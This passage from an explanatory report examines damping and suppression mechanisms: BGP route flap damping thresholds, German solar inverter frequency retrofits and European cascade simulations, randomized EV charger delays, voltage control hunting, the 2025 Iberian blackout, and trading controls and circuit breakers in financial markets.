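In 2006 RIPE advised operators to switch damping off because it did more harm than good. By then more powerful routers could handle more updates, so the benefit of damping had shrunk.

### What each threshold costs

A few extremely unstable routes remained a problem. To find out whether a different threshold could suppress only those routes, Pelsser and colleagues modified a Cisco router's software to calculate penalties without suppressing anything. They connected the router to a large Internet exchange and a major international provider, and logged its penalties for a week in the autumn of 2010. Because the router let every change through, they could calculate the effect of many thresholds on the same traffic.

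About 3% of prefixes caused 36% of the messages, and one prefix had at least 913 updates every hour. More than 100,000 of the roughly 154,000 prefixes that changed at all had fewer than ten updates even in their busiest hour. Pelsser and colleagues call the persistently busy prefixes elephants and the others mice.

The table combines their results with a count of the affected prefixes from *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), the Internet standard based on the same week of data.

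| Suppress threshold | Reduction in update messages | Share above the threshold | Prefixes suppressed at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47% | 14% | 43,342 |
| 4,000 | 26% | 4.2% | 11,253 |
| 6,000 | 19% | 2.1% | 4,352 |
| 12,000 | 11% | 0.63% | 720 |
| 18,000 | 8% | 0.32% | 311 |

The third column gives shares of the penalty readings that the router logged every few minutes, although RIPE presents them as shares of all prefixes. A prefix that flapped for days therefore counts many times. The last column counts each prefix once, and its counts equal 13.2% of the router's table at a threshold of 2,000, 1.3% at 6,000 and 0.22% at 12,000. The two measures differ by a factor of almost three at 12,000, but their curves have the same shape.

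Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 loses more than half of the reduction in messages but spares 90% of the suppressed prefixes. Raising it again to 12,000 lowers the reduction by another 8 percentage points and spares about 3,600 more prefixes. On average, suppressing a prefix at 12,000 prevents about 14 times as many messages as suppressing one at 2,000.

The penalty formula helps explain why so few prefixes reach the higher thresholds. If only withdrawals are counted, a route has to keep disappearing at least every four minutes or so to exceed 6,000, and more often than every two minutes to exceed 12,000. The failure in the five-router example produces a penalty of about 2,500, well below both. With the higher thresholds, damping also responds more slowly to real trouble. A route that disappears once a minute exceeds 2,000 at the third withdrawal, 6,000 at the seventh and 12,000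 only at the seventeenth.

The exact choice of threshold matters little above 12,000. Of the 64 prefixes that stayed above 12,000 for at least six hours, 53 also exceeded 18,000 at some point.

Of the prefixes that exceeded the threshold of 2,000, 68% did so for no more than an hour in the whole week, and Pelsser and colleagues suspect that many of them had suffered only a single failure. They didn't trace the individual causes, so the 14% is only an upper limit on the false suppression that threshold would have caused in their data.

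The estimated reductions in messages come from a single router and leave out interactions between dampers, including the secondary charging that Zhang and colleagues had found. Pelsser and colleagues got very similar penalties when they replayed messages recorded elsewhere on the Internet, so the router's location probably matters less than the missing interactions.

### The recommended values

On this evidence, the 2014 standard recommends a threshold of at least 6,000 for operators who want fairly aggressive damping and at least 12,000 for cautious ones. RIPE had already recommended at least 6,000 in 2013. Both also recommended that manufacturers raise the built-in ceiling on the penalty to 50,000. A router with a ceiling of 12,000 would never suppress any route if its operator chose a higher threshold.

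Raising one number, the threshold, was a much cruder repair than selective damping or notes about causes. Most searches no longer reach the threshold, but the router is no better at telling a search from a fault. However, an owner can make the change alone, without new information from the neighbours.

The standard also suggests a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without acting on them, as the router in the experiment did. An operator could then see which routes a setting would suppress before any customer lost a connection.

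A higher threshold also gives slight protection against deliberate abuse. According to the standard, an attacker can fake flaps so that other networks suppress a victim's prefixes, and with a higher threshold the attacker has to fake more flaps.

In *Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations*, Mosig, Bush and colleagues repeated the study with data from June 2020. They ran software copies of Cisco's and Juniper's versions of the damping rule on messages from 50 observation points in 25 networks. The volume of updates had grown about tenfold since 2010, but the distribution of penalties for IPv4, the older kind of Internet address, had hardly changed. They concluded that the recommended range still holds and favoured a threshold of at least 10,000.

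They also found that, at the manufacturers' default thresholds, 29% of IPv4 prefixes and 37% of the newer IPv6 prefixes would have been suppressed by at least one observation point during the week. These figures are higher than the 14% partly because they combine suppressions at many places. A prefix that one router suppresses may remain reachable from everywhere else.

### Who uses damping now

The 2014 standard advised manufacturers not to change their defaults, because an update might disrupt networks that relied on them. The threshold therefore stayed at 2,000 on Cisco's routers and 3,000 on Juniper's, and only operators who looked for the better values found them. *A look at Route Flap Damping in the wild* (2020), from APNIC, the regional Internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, calls these defaults harmful.

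For years nobody knew how many networks used damping. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020), in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, measured its use by making routes flap on purpose. From seven sites around the world, they announced and withdrew test prefixes at fixed intervals of 1 to 15 minutes. They did this in two-hour bursts, each ending with an announcement and followed by a break of two or six hours. They then searched public archives for the messages that had arrived elsewhere.

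A path without damping passes on changes until the burst ends. With damping, the changes stop partway through the burst, and the final announcement arrives late, once the penalty has decayed. Gray and colleagues counted a delay as a sign of damping only if it lasted at least five minutes, since ordinary announcements took no more than one minute. They classed a path as damped if at least 90% of its bursts showed this pattern.

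This shows that some network on a path uses damping, but not which one. To find it, the researchers compared overlapping paths. If a path through networks A, B and C shows damping and paths through A and B to other places do not, C is the likely cause. Because there were thousands of overlapping paths and some contradicted each other, the researchers used a statistical method that estimates the probability that each network damps a route and the uncertainty of that estimate.

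At the one-minute interval, the method identified 53 of 574 networks, or about 9%, as likely or very likely to use damping. The true share among those networks is probably higher. The test routes started near the centre of the Internet and rarely travelled from a customer to its provider, so the method missed networks that damp only their customers' routes. It can also miss a network that lies behind another damper, because the other damper stops the route changes from reaching it. The 9% doesn't necessarily apply to the rest of the Internet, because the 574 are a small and unrepresentative part of its more than 70,000 networks.

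Gray and colleagues checked their results with the operators and received 75 replies. After they excluded two networks that their method could not have detected, it had found 13 of the remaining 15 that used damping, with no false positives. One of the 13 was the American carrier Verizon, which damped the routes of all but one of its observed neighbours.

Most of the networks with damping stopped suppressing the test routes at update intervals longer than five minutes, which fits the old defaults much better than the recommended values. Feedback from almost 50 operators also showed that about 60% used the manufacturer's settings. The recommended values, which dated from 2013, had therefore not reached most of the routers that needed them. Mosig and colleagues concluded that the most important step now is to change the defaults, or at least to warn anyone who switches damping on with the old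 values. Their group included Bush and Pelsser, who had co-written the standard that advised against changing the defaults.

Operators still disagree about how common damping is. In March 2026, an operator on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list blamed it for slow withdrawals. The network engineer Saku Ytti (2026) replied that "almost no one uses dampening" and that it had not been recommended practice for years. He pointed out that extremely unstable prefixes, with thousands of updates a day, show up wherever anyone publishes routing data. Bush (2026) answered that about 9% of networks use damping with the old settings. When asked for a source, he cited the 2020 study rather than a new measurement. His figure slightly overstates that study's result, because 9% was the share using damping with any settings. If 60% of those networks kept the defaults, between 5 and 6% of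 all networks used the old settings.

Ytti suggested that damping might be useful if it lowered a route's priority instead of suppressing it. A router would then use an unstable route only when it had no better one. In the five-router example, X would have regained its connection as soon as the link returned, because it had no other route. This change would reduce the number of messages less than suppression does. If the fault is at the destination, all the routes to it flap together, and a router that only ranks them lower still has to pass the changes on.

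## Evidence from power grids on shared trip points and random delays

Internet routers each see different messages, so one may suppress a route while its neighbour keeps using it. Devices on a power grid are less independent because they all measure nearly the same thing. European grids carry alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 Hz. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers consume, and falls when they produce less. It is the same from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey, apart from differences that last a few seconds, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators. If a million devices in this area follow the rule "disconnect above 50.2 Hz", they will all disconnect at nearly the same time.

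Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through appliances, is more local. A small solar plant raises the voltage mainly on its own street, so controllers that respond to voltage interact mostly with their neighbours. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), gives the permitted range for customers as within 10% of the nominal value.

### The 50.2 Hz problem

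Until 2011, German solar plants on the low-voltage network had to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The rule was meant to protect people when a fault separates a few streets from the rest of the grid, because the solar plants there can keep the wires live. The frequency in such a small section tends to drift, so a narrow frequency limit is a simple way to detect the separation.

The rule was harmless while there were few solar plants. But by 2011, the consulting firm Ecofys had found that about 9 GW of German solar power could shut down at the same time on a sunny day. BMWi compares this to losing 9 to 13 large power stations, and puts the reserve for the whole European grid at 3 GW.

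Suppose a surplus of 2 GW pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz. The solar plants remove 9 GW, which turns the surplus into a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve. Each plant responds in the right direction, but together they remove 4.5 times the surplus. Three controllers that each remove 80% of a shared error overcorrect in the same way.

ENTSO-E thought it unlikely but realistic that the frequency would reach the 50.2 Hz trigger. At typical demand, the sudden loss of about 2 GW of consumption, for example when the cable that exports power from France to Britain fails, raises the frequency by about 0.1 Hz. This would bring it to 50.2 Hz if it were already at 50.1 Hz, as it sometimes is and was around midday on 4 May 2012. ENTSO-E declined to weigh the cost of prevention against the probability of the event. It argued that a grid must be designed to survive certain faults, just as a building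 must have fire stairs however rare fires are.

### Replacing the shared trip point

*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from FNN, the network technology forum of the German engineering association VDE, estimated that about 315,000 plants needed new settings. The work would cost an estimated €65–175 million, or roughly €200–560 per plant, and take about three years. Most plants needed a technician's visit, because only those well above 100 kW usually allowed remote maintenance. The study excluded plants of 10 kW or less, such as those on single-family homes.

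The government then made the change compulsory. The Bundesregierung's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), or System Stability Ordinance, sets out an order of preference for low-voltage plants:

1. The inverter, the device that converts a solar panel's direct current to alternating current, reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises.
2. If the inverter cannot do this, it gets its own trip point. There are eight possible values between 50.3 and 51.0 Hz, or between 50.25 and 50.95 Hz for inverters with finer settings. Grid operators assign the values so that they spread the capacity evenly.
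3. If even a new trip point would require a new inverter, the plant stays as it is.

*Analyse des realen Verhaltens einer heterogenen PV-Anlagenpopulation bei Überfrequenz-Situationen mithilfe eines Inselnetz-Feldversuchs* (Steinhart, Gratza and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of the gradual reduction. In both, the inverter records its output when the frequency passes 50.2 Hz, then reduces output by 40% of that value per hertz until it disconnects at 51.5 Hz. Under the newer low-voltage rule, output rises again as soon as the frequency falls. Under the older medium-voltage rule, the inverter holds the lowest output it has reached until the frequency is below 50.05 Hz, which is a form of hysteresis.

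The table shows how much of 9 GW each arrangement would remove if all the plants used it and operators spread the trip points evenly.

| Frequency | Shared trip point at 50.2 Hz | Spread trip points | Gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3 Hz | 9 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.4 GW |
| 50.5 Hz | 9 GW | 3.4 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 51.0 Hz | 9 GW | 9 GW | 2.9 GW |

Spread trip points thus cut output about three times as steeply as the gradual reduction does, but no single step removes much more than 1 GW, which the reserve can replace. To prevent repeated switching, the ordinance also requires a tripped plant to wait at least 30 seconds after the frequency has fallen back to its trip point before reconnecting.

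The same ordinance spreads the upper trip points but sets every solar plant's lower one to 47.5 Hz. Below 50 Hz the grid is already short of power, and a generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse. If operators spread the lower trip points between 49 and 50 Hz, each group of plants that disconnected would push the frequency down towards the next group's trip point. It is safer to keep all the plants connected for as long as possible.

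Germany also had this second problem. According to BMWi, wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would have disconnected automatically at 49.5 Hz. An amendment covered about 21,000 of these plants. It forbids them to disconnect because of frequency while it is between 47.5 and 50.2 Hz, and spreads their upper trip points up to 51.5 Hz.

Changing the settings took longer than planned. The last deadline for solar plants was the end of 2014, but in August pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that technicians had finished only about half of some 400,000 plants. The Renewable Energies Agency blamed the number of parties involved, including network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. At the time, ENTSO-E expected Germany and Italy, which had a similar programme, to finish by the end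 of 2015 or possibly 2016. New solar plants had followed new rules since 2011 or 2012, so almost all of this effort went into correcting old settings.

### A simulated cascade across Europe

ENTSO-E also simulated the grid after the German and Italian retrofits, because plants in other countries still had the old settings. The simulation starts on a sunny day with demand at a low 220 GW and frequency at 50.1 Hz, and then 2 GW of consumption is lost.

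When the frequency passes 50.2 Hz, 6,253 MW of generation disconnects. The resulting shortage pulls the frequency down through 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz within seconds, and another 717 MW disconnects on the way. At 49.5 Hz the grid loses more than 5,000 MW at once. The frequency keeps falling towards 49 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins cutting off some customers to save the rest. Before the retrofits, even the first stage of load shedding would not have prevented a collapse when there was a lot of solar and wind power.

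An ordinary shortage can start the lower half of this cascade by itself. In another run, the grid loses 3 GW of generation at 50 Hz, which it is supposed to survive without disconnecting any customers. Generation with trip points between 49.8 and 49.5 Hz then disconnects, removing almost 8 GW more, and load shedding follows.

When ENTSO-E limited the generation that trips at 50.2 Hz to 4,500 MW, the frequency stopped falling just above 49.7 Hz and the cascade ended. ENTSO-E recommended this limit for all of continental Europe. It proposed dividing the limit among countries in proportion to the capacity each had at risk before any retrofit, so that countries that had acted early would not be penalized. No plant owner could have worked out a safe setting alone, because the danger depended on the total capacity at risk across 17 or more countries.

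These results come from a model with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. ENTSO-E checked the model against measurements from real incidents, but no incident had tested the full cascade.

Reconnection also needs damping. ENTSO-E recommends that a plant reconnect automatically only after the frequency has stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for 60 to 300 seconds, and then raise its output by at most 20% of its maximum per minute. A solar plant may therefore take up to ten minutes to return to full power after the grid stabilizes.

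### A field test with 133 solar plants

Steinhart and colleagues tested real inverters by disconnecting part of a network in southern Germany from the main grid. A hydroelectric plant supplied the area, which had about 400 households and small businesses and 133 solar plants with a combined capacity of 1.47 MW. The researchers changed the frequency by switching electric heaters on and off.

The older plants with the shared trip point of 50.2 Hz did not disconnect at exactly the same moment. They took about two seconds to disconnect, and some did so before the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. One plant in an earlier test always disconnected at 50.15 Hz. Such small differences would do little to protect a continental grid against the loss of several gigawatts.

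The differences in reconnection were more useful. The rules allow these plants to return at full power after 30 seconds. In practice, inverters waited for different lengths of time, then increased their output over several seconds. Measurements of individual plants included waits of 72, 82 and 83 seconds. The plants as a group came back over about 70 seconds.

The researchers then simulated the return of 900 kW of solar power to the same small grid. Compared with a simultaneous return, spreading the increase over seven seconds reduced the largest frequency deviation by 27%, and spreading it over 70 seconds reduced it by 92%. Only the 70-second return kept the frequency below 50.2 Hz. In the other two cases, some of the plants would have tripped again. With a cooldown alone, the fixed wait would have set the period of the oscillation, and the cycle could have repeated about every 30 seconds.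 Accidental jitter in the inverters' waits prevented this, but the jitter came from differences between products, so an area where everyone bought the same model might not have it.

The test also showed that trip points spread evenly across a large region can be spread unevenly in one village. Between 50.2 and 51.0 Hz, the local plants reduced their output by 98% per hertz, compared with 40% for the standard curve. Above 51.0 Hz, the reduction was only 16% per hertz, because the area had no plants with trip points that high.

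Some inverters did not respond to frequency as their rules required. Two plants of about 100 kW at the same site should both have used the medium-voltage curve, but one still tripped at 50.2 Hz and the other followed the low-voltage curve. The records were too incomplete to predict what the inverters would do for up to a quarter of the installed capacity in the area. Total output still matched expectations fairly well.

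Dead bands make such faults hard to find. A VDE FNN guideline warns that undesirable behaviour in many small generators can go unnoticed for a long time, until the frequency leaves a dead band of 0.2 Hz either side of 50 Hz or part of the grid splits off. Operators used to check large power stations individually, which is not feasible with huge numbers of small generators. *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* (McGovan, 2025) reports the solar industry association's view that new German rules keep the risk low, partly because they require local grid operators to check regularly that they can control solar plants.

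### Random delays for car chargers

Electric cars can cause a similar surge on the demand side. If many owners set their chargers to start when electricity becomes cheaper, the chargers all switch on in the same minute. To prevent this, the UK Government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require jitter in Great Britain. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely.

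A million 7 kW chargers add 7 GW of demand if they start together. If their starts are spread over 600 seconds, demand rises by about 12 MW per second and the average charger waits five minutes. With the longer limit of 1,800 seconds, demand rises by about 4 MW per second and the average wait is 15 minutes. Since a car usually needs hours to charge overnight, either delay makes little difference to its owner.

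However, the random delay does not lower peak demand. Spreading out retries lowers their peak because each one takes a fraction of a second, but a car that starts charging at 22:06 is still charging at 22:10, when the last of the million chargers switches on and the total reaches 7 GW. The delay does give the grid operator ten minutes to bring more power stations into use.

The regulations exempt a charger from the delay in three cases:

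- The owner or another user has overridden it.
- An equivalent random delay has already applied, so the charger does not wait twice.
- The charger is providing a "response" service, in which it adjusts its consumption to help balance the grid.

The last exemption avoids harmful false suppression, because a charger that waited ten minutes could not help with a sudden shortage. But the exempt chargers may all respond at once, so the operator has to know how many there are. Owners who override the delay also bring back part of the surge. If one in ten did so, 0.7 GW would still start together. Owners have little incentive to do this, since it saves them only about five minutes.

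The UK Government's December 2021 regulations came into force on 30 June 2022. *Smart Charging Process Evaluation*, from the British energy department (DESNZ), reviews how they were put into practice but does not measure how much the random delay smoothed demand. In March 2026, the enforcement authority, OPSS, published *Assessing compliance with the EVSCP Regulations 2021*, a study by the testing company TÜV SÜD of ways to check chargers against the rules. These checks matter because a charger, like the German inverters, protects the grid only if it works as documented.

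### Slopes, steps and waits in voltage control

Many inverters also help control voltage, and their settings involve a trade-off between oscillation and uncorrected error. Suppose strong sunshine raises the voltage on a street by 10 volts, and each kilovar (the unit of reactive power) an inverter absorbs lowers it by 0.5 volts. Under the proportional droop rule, with a slope of 1 kilovar per volt, the voltage settles 6.7 volts too high. A steeper slope corrects more of the error, but the limit of stability is 2 kilovars per volt. Above that slope, the voltage swings more widely at each step until the inverter reaches its maximum output.

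The error settles at d/(1 + sχ) if sχ is less than 1, where d is the disturbance, s is the slope and χ is the voltage change per kilovar. An inverter that follows this simple rule therefore always leaves more than half of the disturbance uncorrected. Doubling χ halves the steepest safe slope.

This limit is higher if the inverter also uses its previous output. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* describes a "delayed droop" rule, which adds a fraction τ of the inverter's previous output to the output that the droop rule gives. In the single-inverter example, the voltage then settles if sχ is less than 1 + τ, with a remaining error of d(1 − τ)/(1 − τ + sχ).

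| Slope, kilovars per volt | Fraction of previous output added | Outcome | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | Settles | 6.7 V |
| 1.8 | 0 | Settles after many swings | 5.3 V |
| 2.2 | 0 | Growing oscillation | – |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | Settles | 3.1 V |
| 2.2 | 1 | Settles | 0 V |

With τ = 1, the inverter adjusts its previous output instead of calculating a new one from scratch. *Parameter Conditions to Prevent Voltage Oscillations Caused by LTC-Inverter Hunting* (2021) gives the condition for this version. For one inverter, the gain must be between 0 and 2/χ, which is 4 kilovars per volt here. For several inverters, the condition depends on all their gains and on the line between them. The rule removes the whole error, but like other integral action, it may never settle if neighbouring inverters' readings differ slightly.

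The "LTC" in that title is a load tap changer, a switch that changes a transformer's output voltage in fixed steps. Grid engineers call flapping "hunting". Suppose each step is 2 volts and the tap changer acts on any error above 0.8 volts. An error of 1 volt becomes −1 volt, then 1 volt again, and the switch wears out without making the error any smaller. To prevent this, the dead band must extend at least 1 volt either side of the target, so customers have to accept an error of up to 1 volt.

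Tap changers in series also need different waits. Suppose two transformers, one behind the other, have 2-volt steps and dead bands of 1.5 volts either side of the target, and the supply drops by 2 volts. If both wait 30 seconds, both raise the voltage. The voltage is then correct for customers behind the first transformer but 2 volts too high for those behind the second, which has to step back down 30 seconds later. If the second transformer waits 60 seconds instead, the first corrects the voltage before the second acts, so the second does nothing. However, when a drop starts on the line between the two transformers, customers behind the second wait 60 seconds for a correction instead of 30.

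### Overvoltage disconnections in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In its final report, published in March 2026, a 49-member expert panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections in Spain (ENTSO-E, 2026).

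ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* lists three key events from an expert panel's report on the blackout, which the panel called the first of its kind. All three were disconnections because of overvoltage. The first was in Granada and the second in Badajoz. In the third, generators disconnected at almost the same time in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres.

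Overvoltage trips protect equipment, but they can also cause the voltage to keep rising. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing any reactive power it had been absorbing, and the lines that carried its output become less heavily loaded. Both effects tend to raise the voltage, which can trip the next generator. The German solar plants would have overcorrected the frequency, whereas each overvoltage trip tends to push the voltage further from normal. Spreading the trip points, as Germany did for high frequencies, might slow such a cascade but would not remove its cause.

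Some generators apparently disconnected when the rules did not require it. Particle.news' *ENTSO‑E Final Report on Iberian Blackout Issues 22 Fixes*, a news aggregator's summary, says that a trip at a substation near Granada removed about 335 MW although the voltage was below the legal threshold. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a reposted news article, says that many small solar inverters tripped on overvoltage during certain periods that day, and that small plants can be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the fact that an inverter measures the voltage at its own terminals, which may differ from the voltage the grid operator measures.

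The panel's recommendations cover voltage control, oscillations and the way generators disconnect, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The panel also recommends better measurement. Digital Substation reports that too few devices were recording the grid's state in fine detail for the panel to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the last minutes.

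Particle.news also reports a proposal to lower the maximum operating voltage of Spain's transmission grid from 435 to 420 kilovolts, the common European limit. This would widen the gap between the maximum operating voltage and the level at which generators trip. If a generator trips at 440 kilovolts, the gap would grow from 5 to 20 kilovolts. Operators would have more room to correct a voltage rise before the first generator disconnected, but they would need more equipment or generators that can absorb reactive power to keep the voltage below the new limit.

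## Evidence from financial markets on halts, order limits and kill switches

Traders act on what they expect other traders to do. If an exchange stops all trading once prices have fallen by 7%, some traders may sell at 6% so that they aren't stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt nearer. Markets therefore provide evidence of how damping tools work when participants respond to the tools themselves, whereas a solar inverter with a trip point of 50.2 Hz does not disconnect early in anticipation of its neighbours disconnecting.

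Damping in markets works at two levels. Trading firms check their own programs' orders before sending them, and exchanges restrict prices or stop trading for everyone.

### Limits inside the trading firm

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow RTS 6, a set of technical standards under the MiFID II directive on financial markets. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, gives national supervisors non-binding guidance on applying these standards. ESMA expects firms to use five controls for every instrument they trade by algorithm, unless a control does not fit the strategy or another control already serves the same purpose.

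| Control | What it limits | Kind of damping tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Distance between an order's price and a reference price | Output bound |
| Maximum order value | Money value of an order | Step limit |
| Maximum order volume | Number of shares or contracts in an order | Step limit |
| Maximum message limit | Number of messages sent to the exchange in a given time | Rate limit |
| Repeated execution throttle | Number of times a strategy may run before a person has to re-enable it | Kill threshold |

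RTS 6 also requires kill functionality, which lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange at once in an emergency. If a person has to decide to use it, how quickly it works depends on how soon that person notices the problem.

How well a price collar works depends on its reference price. Suppose a program may sell at most 5% below the last traded price. If each sale becomes the new reference, ten sales can take a $100 share to $59.87 without breaching the collar, so the collar limits only how fast the price falls. A 5% collar around the previous day's close of $100 would stop the program at $95, much as a fixed ceiling would have stopped the two booksellers' price spiral. But if bad news had cut the share's value to $90, that collar would block sales at any price buyers would realistically pay.

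Limits on order size can also miss faults that produce many small orders. Execution programs usually split a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. Suppose a client wants to sell 10,000 shares, the firm allows 20,000 per order, and the program sends 100 at a time. If a fault stops the program from tracking how many shares it has sold, it can keep sending 100-share orders indefinitely, and each one will pass the check. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders.

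The briefing also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader cannot override a hard block, directly or by splitting the order. A soft block has a lower threshold and only warns the trader, who can dismiss the warning, preferably by retyping the order details. Hard blocks are compulsory, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

Nordic share prices crashed for a few minutes on 2 May 2022. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined Citigroup's London trading business in 2024, found that a trader there had meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created a basket of shares worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a warning without reading all of it, and no hard block rejected the whole basket.

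ESMA and national regulators responded to the crash by reviewing firms' order controls in 2024. Most firms had built them into their trading and risk management, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The briefing does not report how many firms fell short, or in which of the five controls.

Hard blocks can cause false suppression, because a correct but unusually large order has to wait until risk and compliance staff review the limit. ESMA lets each firm set its own limits and expects firms to record how often each control is triggered. That count helps firms find limits that are far too tight or too loose, but it doesn't distinguish the mistakes a control caught from the good orders it delayed.

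The limits can also become outdated when the firm changes its own program. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change in behaviour. It suggests retesting whenever a firm retrains a machine-learning component or changes its risk controls.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because its program lost count of its child orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its 2013 order against the firm:

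1. Knight installed new code on its order router, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.
2. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which Knight no longer used but had never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch turned the old function back on.
3. The old function was supposed to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that kept the count, so the function never stopped.

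The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares.

The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. At that morning's average rate, the positions passed the limit within about a second, so an automatic block would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight relied on people to watch its exposure, and they first had to work out what was wrong. An internal system had sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but the system was not designed to raise alarms, and staff did not act on the emails. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made matters worse because the old function then started on those servers too.

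A running total of purchases and sales would have worked without anyone diagnosing the fault, but the people who decided to shut the system down were still looking for the fault.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, an automatic pause at an exchange had apparently worked very well. According to a 2010 report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, a large investor had begun to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

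The price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. In the last 14 seconds, high-speed traders traded over 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were passing around contracts that hardly anyone wanted to keep.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. The system calculates where these waiting orders would take the price and pauses trading if that is outside a set range, rather than reacting to the size of the fall. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover.

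The timing suggests that the pause helped, and according to the report, selling pressure eased and buyers returned during those seconds. But nobody can observe what the price would have done without it. The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, some of them to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The market-wide halt did not trigger, because it then required a fall of 10%.

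### Price bands on 24 August 2015

US regulators responded with price bands for individual securities. For most large companies, the bands lie 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, with wider bands at the start and end of the trading day. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for at least five minutes. Because the bands move with the average, they slow a fall but don't limit how far the price can eventually drop.

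On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a plunge in China. Murray's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that exchanges had paused more than 1,200 stocks and exchange-traded funds. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities, so the *Journal*'s figure is probably a count of halts. Each affected security was halted 2.7 times on average, and a single pause was often not enough to restore an orderly price.

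The halts also interfered with each other. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and traders normally keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some shares in the basket have stopped trading, those traders can't calculate the basket's value exactly or complete the second half of the trade, so they offer less for the fund or stop quoting a price. The fund's price falls, and its own price band may then halt trading in it too. Internet routers with flap damping prolonged each other's suppressions in a similar way, although each router followed its rule correctly.

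A commentator Murray cites thought the halts did little to stop the fall while buyers were disappearing. This is plausible but hard to test, because the same rules applied to all the securities that might have served as a comparison.

### How a foreseeable halt can bring itself nearer

The magnet effect, which Subrahmanyam proposed in 1994, is the tendency of a price to move towards a known halt threshold because traders act before the halt. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, summarises his model. In the model, traders who have to sell would normally spread their sales over two periods to avoid depressing the price. If a halt might close the second period, they sell everything in the first, which makes the price swing more and the halt more likely.

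Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach the same result without assuming that anyone has to sell. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) set out the mechanism in an earlier draft of the same paper, with a single stock that pays out at the end of the day and two groups of investors. One group judges the stock's prospects correctly. The other overreacts to news, so it tends to be too pessimistic after a fall. The argument runs as follows:

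1. While the market is open, the more optimistic group borrows from the other to hold extra stock. This is safe because it can sell a little after each piece of bad news.
2. When the price hits the threshold, the market closes until the end of the day. Nobody can sell during that time, so an investor with debts could lose everything.
3. The optimists therefore have to repay their loans before the market closes, and they sell stock to do it.
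4. Only the pessimists can buy. The price has to fall until they are willing to put all their wealth into the stock.
5. Everybody can foresee this, so the optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold.

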